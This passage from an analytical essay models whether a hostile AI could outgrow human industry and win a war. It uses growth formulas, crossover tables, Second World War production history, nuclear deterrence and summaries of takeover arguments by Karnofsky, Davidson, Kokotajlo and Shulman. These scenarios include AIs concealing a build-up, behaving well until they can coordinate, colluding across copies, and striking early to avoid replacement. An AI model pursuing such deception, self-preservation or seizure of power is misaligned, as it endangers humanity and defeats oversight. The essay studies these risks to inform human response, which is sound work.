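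The Soviet Union made a similar gamble before the Second World War. Harrison (2008), in *Stalinism and the Economics of Wartime*, argues that industrialisation under Stalin created the specialised mass-production plants that later supplied the Red Army. The choice between growth and arms was less stark than in the model, because the country built arms plants along with its heavy industry. An AI would probably have to do the same. A steelworks can supply either use, but a machine-tool factory would need time to convert to making missiles, and the AI is unlikely to know in advance when an enemy will attack.

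### Losses during the war

Fighting would also destroy some of the AI's industry. Chakraborty (2026), in *The Economics of War*, uses a growth model that includes both arms spending and destruction. With *P* for yearly output per unit of capital, the growth rate is

*g* = *s*(1 − *m*)*P* − *δ* − *d*

where *m* is the share of output that goes to the military, *s* is the share of the remainder that producers reinvest, *δ* is ordinary wear and *d* is the share of capital that the war destroys each year. Arms production lowers the first term and enemy attacks raise the last, so a side that must arm heavily can withstand less bombing.

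An industry that doubles every year stops growing if it loses half its capital each year, because the loss cancels the doubling. In general, an industry that doubles every *T* years stops growing when the share of its capital destroyed each year reaches 1 − 2^(−1/*T*).

| Doubling time without losses | Yearly loss that stops growth | Doubling time if 20% is lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 75% | 7 months |
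| 1 year | 50% | 18 months |
| 20 months | 34% | 43 months |
| 2 years | 29% | 67 months |

An AI that started at 1 per cent and reinvested everything would catch up in 6.6 years, or in 9.8 if it lost a fifth of its capital each year. If it also diverted half its output to weapons, it would need more than 27 years to match people's yearly arms output. Either the capital losses or the weapons production alone would delay it far less.

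These thresholds are high compared with the losses assumed in economic models of war. For a war between the United States and Iran, Chakraborty assumes, for illustration, that fighting destroys 1 per cent of American capital and 3 per cent of Iranian capital a year. Losing 3 per cent a year would lengthen a one-year doubling time by about two weeks. An industry built for rapid growth would also be unusually good at repair, because the plants that make new machinery can replace what the enemy destroys.

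But the model spreads the damage evenly, which a competent attacker would not do. Allied bombers almost stopped German production of aviation petrol while destroying far less than half of German industry. If the AI's factories all relied on a few power stations or chip plants, attackers could stop its growth by destroying far less of its industry than the table gives. They would have to keep attacking, though, because destroying half the AI's industry once would set it back by only one doubling.

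### When people automate too

The comparison so far assumes that only the AI's industry compounds. Human states could build automated factories too, and people already run the plants that make today's robots. If both sides' industries doubled at the same rate, their relative size would stay the same. Forethought gives the example of the American economy, which it puts at eight times the size of Britain's. If both grew equally fast, that ratio would not change. Likewise, if the humans' automated industry started a hundred times larger than the AI's and grew at the same rate, it would stay a hundred times larger.

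If people's industry compounded more slowly, doubling every *U* years, a starting advantage of *R* to 1 would last for

log₂(*R*) / (1/*T* − 1/*U*) years

A 100-to-1 advantage for human-run industry would last 13.3 years if its output doubled every two years and the output of AI-run industry doubled every year. It would last almost 20 years if human-run industry doubled its output every 18 months instead.

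It is more likely that people would start with a small automated sector alongside a large ordinary industry. Suppose the sector's output is *B* at the start and doubles as fast as the AI's, while ordinary industry adds the fixed amount *H*. The crossover time becomes

*T* × log₂(*H* / (*A* − *B*))

If *B* is half of *A*, people gain one doubling time. If it is nine tenths of *A*, they gain 3.3. If it is at least *A*, the AI never catches up. To stay ahead, people would therefore need only as much automated industry as the AI had, growing just as fast, rather than automated industry on the scale of their whole war economy.

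That condition is hard to rely on because people would have to start as early as the AI did. They would also need AI systems to run the factories, and would have to be sure those systems would not join the other side.

### If doubling times shorten

When growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a lead widens even if both sides follow the same rule. Forethought models this with the equation

*Y* = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

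where *Y*₀ is starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is proportional to output, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose two separate economies start at 60 and 40, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio is 2 by the time the larger economy has doubled, 3 when it has quadrupled and 6 when it has grown tenfold.

Forethought points out that countries that trade with one another behave like a single economy, so a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest if the rest traded freely among themselves. Similarly, human states that shared parts and designs could outgrow an AI with less automated industry than they had combined. If the AI had more than half of all automated industry, it would outgrow them.

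Copying the leader's robots would slow the divergence. Forethought considers this the most serious objection to the idea that a leader would outgrow everyone else, because a rival can buy or steal a robot and take it apart. Davidson is less certain about this than about any other point. War would end ordinary sales, but rivals could still study captured machines.

Cutting off trade would also reduce output. Forethought supposes that a sudden break between the United States and other countries might reduce everyone's output to a third. If both sides' output fell by the same proportion, the crossover time would not change, but if only the AI's output fell to a third, it would lose 1.6 doublings.

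If people have a fixed production ceiling and no automated industry, an AI whose doubling time keeps shrinking overtakes them sooner than one whose doubling time stays fixed. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. An AI that started at 1 per cent of the human ceiling would overtake after 4.7 years. One that started at 0.1 per cent would take 5.4 years, instead of 10 with a fixed doubling time. Starting ten times smaller would therefore delay the crossover by less than a year, because the extra doublings would come when growth was fastest.

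Construction time limits this speed-up. In the single-industry model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, if new capital takes six months to enter service, making it eight times as productive shortens the doubling time from 12 months to only three and a half. Shortening construction would then speed up growth more than further improvements to the AI's machines.

### How long would people stay ahead?

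The doubling time matters most, because the crossover time is proportional to it. If people thought the AI's industry doubled every year when it doubled every six months, the crossover would come in half the time they expected, or 3.3 years early at a starting capacity of 1 per cent. If they underestimated the AI's starting capacity fivefold, about as badly as Allied intelligence once overestimated German tank production, the crossover would come 2.3 doublings early, or 2.3 years at one doubling a year. Misjudging their own ceiling by a factor of two would change the crossover time by one doubling.

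Starting capacity affects the result only through its logarithm, but the plausible range is so wide that it still matters a great deal. A hundredfold difference shifts the crossover by 6.6 doublings. Turning the formula round gives the largest starting capacity at which people would stay ahead for a given time:

*A*/*H* = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

| People stay ahead for | Doubling every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
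|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.6% | 12.5% | 35% |
| 5 years | 0.1% | 3.1% | 18% |
| 10 years | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 3.1% |

Three years is close to a minimum for a full mobilisation, since the American curve takes about that long to climb from 5 to 92 per cent of the ceiling. Any time people spend noticing the AI's build-up and agreeing on a response adds to that. If the AI started at 1 per cent, doubled every year and went unnoticed for two years, people would have 4.6 years left and would be at or near full production for only the last year and a half.

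An AI that owned or managed scattered firms, with a starting capacity of 0.6 to 6 per cent, would take four to seven and a half years to overtake the human surge if its capacity doubled every year. That is probably enough time for people to act if they notice early. An AI that kept control of most of a major economy, starting at 22 to 50 per cent, would need only one to two years, and people might never get ahead unless they had mobilised beforehand.

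People could gain the most time by acting before the AI's industry could run without them. Shutting down nine tenths of the plants an AI managed would gain them 3.3 doubling times, slightly more than the three they would gain by destroying half of the AI's industry three times. This would work only while those plants still had people in them who could switch the machines off.

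## Would the side that produces more win?

A crossover time would decide a conflict only if the side that makes more weapons usually wins.

### Economic size in the two world wars

The Second World War supports the idea that the side that produces more wins, but only from the war's third year. According to Harrison's *The economics of World War II* (1998), surprise, speed and fighting skill mattered more than economic size until about the end of 1941, and at times Germany and Japan seemed close to complete success. A war of attrition followed, in which the Allies could replace their losses and recover from their mistakes. The combined GDP of the Allied great powers was 2.4 times that of the Axis before the war, 2 times in 1941 and 3.3 times in 1944.

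Those ratios count the United States and the Soviet Union as Allies from the start. Britain and France alone, without their colonies, produced about 70 per cent as much as Germany, Italy and Japan. Which countries joined the war therefore mattered at least as much as how fast their factories grew.

*Why the Rich Won* (Harrison, 2004) compares the two sides' forces and arms output in both world wars. The table gives each Allied figure as a multiple of the enemy's. The ratios for soldiers are based on people mobilised in the first war and years served in the second.

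| | First World War | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Rifles | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Artillery and other guns | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Machine guns | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Aircraft | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Tanks and other armoured vehicles | 89 | 4.3 |

Harrison accepts that leadership and morale matter, but argues that they tended to even out as defeated armies learned from their losses, so resources decided the outcome. Germany lacked the resources to recover from Stalingrad as the Allies had recovered from Gallipoli in 1915. But rich countries needed time to turn wealth into weapons, and the aggressors in both world wars planned to win before that happened, as Germany did in France in 1940.

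Two wars with many of the same countries on each side can't establish a general rule, and the eastern front fits the pattern badly. In 1942 Germany had a substantially larger economy than the Soviet Union, yet the Soviet Union made far more tanks and eventually won. Harrison attributes this to Stalin's command economy, which could turn an unusually large share of its output into military power. An AI that did not have to keep a population fed and content might do the same, so it could become dangerous while its industry was still smaller than humanity's.

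The Axis gained less from seizing industry than it had hoped. Incomes fell wherever Germany and Japan conquered, and resources became harder to extract. An AI that seized factories would probably have similar trouble unless its machines could replace their workers.

### Weapons that never reached the front

A side's output and the force it can bring to a battle may differ greatly. The historian Phillips O'Brien, writing for VoxEU, argues that the Allies won mainly by destroying weapons before the enemy could use them. Bombing and submarine attacks deprived German and Japanese factories of materials, damaged the factories, and made it harder to move finished weapons to the front. German armour losses at Kursk, one of the largest tank battles, came to about 0.2 per cent of a year's arms output.

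Many weapons were lost before they reached the enemy. Between November 1942 and June 1944, the Japanese navy lost 5,889 aircraft outside combat and 2,754 in combat, according to John Alexander's review of O'Brien's *How the War Was Won*. Poor pilot training was a major cause of the losses outside combat. An AI would have an advantage here because it could copy skilled piloting software into every new aircraft, but it would still have to supply fuel, spare parts and transport.

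A country can also produce the wrong weapons. Alexander notes that Germany spent as much on V-2 rockets as on all its armoured vehicles during the war, although the rockets had little military effect.

In *World War II*, Harrison (2015) accepts much of O'Brien's argument. Around 1944, Japan, the United States, Germany and Britain each devoted about two thirds or more of their arms production to air and naval weapons, while the Soviet Union devoted a third. But Harrison thinks O'Brien undervalues territory. Aircraft need bases and factories need land, and the Allies finally disarmed Germany only when their infantry occupied it. American B-29 bombers could reach Japan only after American troops had captured the Mariana Islands.

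Both historians treat production as essential, but O'Brien's evidence implies that each side could greatly reduce how much equipment the other got into battle. An AI might field far less than it made if its factories were within range of human bombers and its supplies travelled by sea.

### When the stronger side loses

Stronger powers have often failed to defeat weaker ones. Ivan Arreguin-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* examines 200 wars since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other. The stronger side won 71.5 per cent of them. That share fell from 88 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 49 per cent in the second half of the twentieth, when the stronger side won about 21 of 43 wars. The losers included the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, after a decade of fighting there.

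Arreguin-Toft measures power by multiplying a country's population by the size of its armed forces, so these figures don't directly test whether arms production wins wars. He argues that strategy explains the results. The stronger side usually wins when both sides fight the same way, but a weaker side can do well by refusing to fight on its opponent's terms, as guerrillas do. Outside help also mattered, since the superpowers often armed each other's enemies.

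This record is less reassuring for people than it might seem. The United States could leave Vietnam without losing much of its own territory or wealth, but an AI whose factories were on the same planet as a hostile population would have nowhere to withdraw to. Occupying powers have also usually wanted the local people to work, pay taxes or accept a government, and an AI with enough robots would need none of that.

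Early in a conflict, people would have the armies and most of the industry. The AI might only have to survive until its own industry had grown, which it could do by avoiding open battle, as weaker human forces have done.

### What nuclear weapons change

Nuclear weapons weaken the link between production and power. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times North Korea's, but the United States can't dictate to either, because each could respond to an attack with nuclear weapons. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who study AI and national security, argue that AI can give a state only limited dominance over a rival whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike and retaliate.

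In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks a large lead in AI could remove that protection. Stopping a missile now costs much more than building one. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender can't keep up. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, a country could afford to stop the few enemy missiles that survived its first strike. Cheaper satellites and underwater drones might also help it find submarines and mobile launchers. Pimpale expects AI to reduce the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

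There is little evidence for a tenfold reduction in costs. Pimpale cites two rocket companies that spend 28 to 48 per cent of their budgets on research and development and 21 or 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for nothing, their costs would fall only two- or threefold. For a tenfold fall, the cost of making and launching the rockets would also have to drop by two thirds to four fifths. Pimpale thinks components could become much cheaper too, because much of their price covers engineering and testing.

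*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that nuclear weapons would probably only buy time for states without a comparable AI base.

These arguments mostly concern states. Against an AI, people's nuclear arsenals would matter most at the beginning, because they already exist and could destroy a known industrial site whatever either side was producing. But people would find it hard to use that threat against computers in their own cities, and an AI could keep copies of itself in several countries.

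### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post doesn't depend on AI inventing better weapons. Karnofsky supposes that AIs have roughly human abilities and, for whatever reason, work together to overthrow humanity. Training the first such AI might take 10^30 calculations, and running one copy might take 10^14 a second. The computers that trained it could then supply

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

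of work, or about 300 million years. They could run some 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

People could still switch the computers off, so Karnofsky says the AIs would first need somewhere safe from interference, perhaps property that human allies officially owned. There they could accumulate money, computers and factories. They might also acquire enough destructive power to make governments hesitate to attack, as many small countries have. By then, people would probably have done most of the work of spreading AI through the economy, because it was profitable.

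The post sets this scenario in about 2036, and a published critique argues that it leaves out the politics of the years before then. The United States and China would each see a rival's lead in AI as a grave threat. At 2021 prices, 10^30 calculations would have cost about $10 trillion, so governments would probably fund and direct the project. They might use the AI for weapons, surveillance and mining instead of general research, and might attack each other's computing sites.

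The critique also questions whether anyone could quickly find useful work for hundreds of millions of AIs. New products need physical testing, manufacturing and often official approval, and the first developer's lead might last only six months to two years. The critique still describes an AI takeover as plausible and says it wouldn't require so many copies. Military competition could make a takeover easier, since governments might themselves build secure sites with independent power and protection from missiles. The critique therefore gives good reasons to doubt that a takeover would happen the way Karnofsky describes, but much weaker reasons to doubt a takeover itself.

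### Outproducing and outgrowing everyone else

Binder argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, from shells to drones. It would need no workers to make them and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them, so a country with few people could field more firepower than a much larger one. This would remove the limit American planners faced in 1943, when the army and the factories competed for the same people.

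A two-year head start, with its fourfold lead in output, would be a larger advantage than the Allies had over the Axis in 1944. This assumes that the rival automates later or not at all. The comparison also does not account for whether the leader could protect its factories while its lead was growing.

Tom Davidson asks whether a leading country could dominate without fighting. In the Forethought post on outgrowing the world, he concludes that a country or trading bloc could probably do so if growth kept accelerating and it started with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain's weight in the world economy grew about eightfold, and a similar change would take the American share to about 70 per cent. (The eightfold increase has to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because eight times 25 per cent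 is impossible.)

Davidson thinks the leading country would succeed only if it worked hard to keep its technology from spreading. The country's companies would want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. An American AI might direct German workers in German factories, and the new robots would be made in Germany. A government could forbid such sales, but it would give up income and might lose customers to China. Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would attack to stop the leader.

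Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, thinks a small technological lead could be enough to win. If AI made technology advance 100 times as fast as now, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Foreign engineers who bought a new machine and took it apart would still need months to copy it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spies would have fewer people to recruit, because AIs would be doing the secret work. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world, provided nobody attacked it or strictly blockaded it.

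Davidson replied that other countries would have AI too, and could use it to copy machines faster. Companies with rare skills, such as ASML, could also refuse the leader's terms and wait a few months to deal with the runner-up. He accepted that Kokotajlo's outcome was possible if factories and equipment could double in less than three months soon after AI research had taken off. Binder calculates a much slower rate for a fully automated economy, with a doubling roughly once a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would give a country only 1.4 times as much industry as an otherwise equal rival, so most of the advantage in Kokotajlo's scenario would have to come from better technology.

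### Supply lines and early strikes

Sceptics reply that an AI would need fuel, electricity, spare parts and transport just as people do. Without maintenance, the grid might fail within days, which would shut down the AI's computers. An AI could therefore defeat human governments and still lose the industry it depended on. To avoid this, it would first have to automate much of the economy. That could take years, during which people could attack or blockade it.

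One answer is that an AI could start again on a small scale. Solar panels can work for 30 years and chips for decades, so a few robots could salvage parts and repair one another while they slowly rebuilt industry. The argument that an AI could survive this way is reasonable if people are already gone, but weak if they can still bomb the solar panels.

The wartime record supports the sceptics on logistics. Japan could not ship enough bauxite, or aluminium ore, from its conquered territories, so it built far fewer aircraft than it might have. An AI confined to one region could face the same problem. The objection is much weaker for an AI that already has fully automated mines, factories and power stations operating on several continents.

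### Would people act in time?

The case for early action assumes that people recognise the danger while AI-run industry is still small. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. There are often signs of trouble before civil wars and revolutions, but the fighting starts quite suddenly, once people see that others will join them. The AIs could behave well until they saw the same, and governments might notice them accumulating property but not know why.

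The United States and its allies have acted early against rival states by restricting exports of advanced AI chips. Davidson regards this as a first step towards keeping the technology from authoritarian countries. The restrictions show that these governments will give up some sales for a future military advantage, but they are weaker evidence that the governments would restrict their own most profitable systems. Past estimates of rivals' production have also often been badly wrong.

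Fear might also cause people to act too early or against the wrong target. Pimpale warns that if states merely came to believe AI was undermining their nuclear forces, they might build more weapons and leave themselves less time to decide whether to launch. A country falling behind could sabotage the leader's AI projects, but only before the gap became too large. Such attacks might slow a dangerous AI by accident, but they could also start a war between human states, which would give each side more reason to hand its factories and weapons to AI.

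### Whose side would other AI systems take?

If rival companies and governments each had powerful AI, many of these systems might oppose a single hostile one. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable objection to many stories about AI takeovers, but thinks it fails if the AIs share goals that conflict with people's and are willing to cooperate. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs compared with people, whoever nominally owned the AIs. People might have to shut down systems that their own economies relied on, which would lower their output when they needed it most.

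There is no direct evidence about a conflict of this kind. Copies of one AI would have the same training, so they might predict one another's behaviour well and find cooperation easy. Systems from different companies would have less in common and would need to trust one another's promises, which people find difficult despite sharing a long evolutionary history.

Both world wars suggest that cooperation among allies helps a lot. Harrison thinks the Allies pooled their resources and decisions more fully than their enemies did, so simple totals understate their advantage. If some capable AI systems stayed loyal to people, people could build automated factories too, and the hostile AI might never overtake them.

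### Could an AI afford to wait?

Germany and Japan gambled on short wars because they were likely to lose long ones. An AI whose share of industry was growing every year would instead have reason to wait. Carl Shulman argues in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*) that if a hostile AI waited, rival states might build robot industries and armies that it would later control.

This argument rests on familiar incentives, since states already compete for military advantage and companies automate when it saves money. An AI that received its factories this way would start with far more industry than one that had to build in secret, and much of the reasoning about crossover times would no longer apply.

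Waiting has risks for the AI as well. Its owners might replace it with a newer model with different goals, discover what it intended, or give the most important factories to another system. An AI that expected any of these might act while it was still weak. People would then have a much better chance of winning, because they would still control most industry and could cut off its power.

### Could it win without an industrial war?

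Output would matter much less if an AI could disable human forces before they mobilised. Karnofsky mentions taking control of other people's computers and equipment, or developing extremely destructive weapons, as alternatives to building a larger army. Germany's defeat of France shows that an attacker can win before economic strength has time to matter.

The same wars show how hard it is to defeat a very large opponent quickly. Germany failed to defeat the Soviet Union in 1941, and Japan never conquered all of China, which was poor but enormous. Humanity is larger and more widely spread than either country's population was. But an AI that already ran computers and machines around the world might be able to attack everywhere at once, which neither Germany nor Japan could do.

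Even if the AI won quickly, it would still need industry. If it disabled human armies before its own machines could run power stations and make replacement parts, it would have to persuade or force people to keep doing that work.
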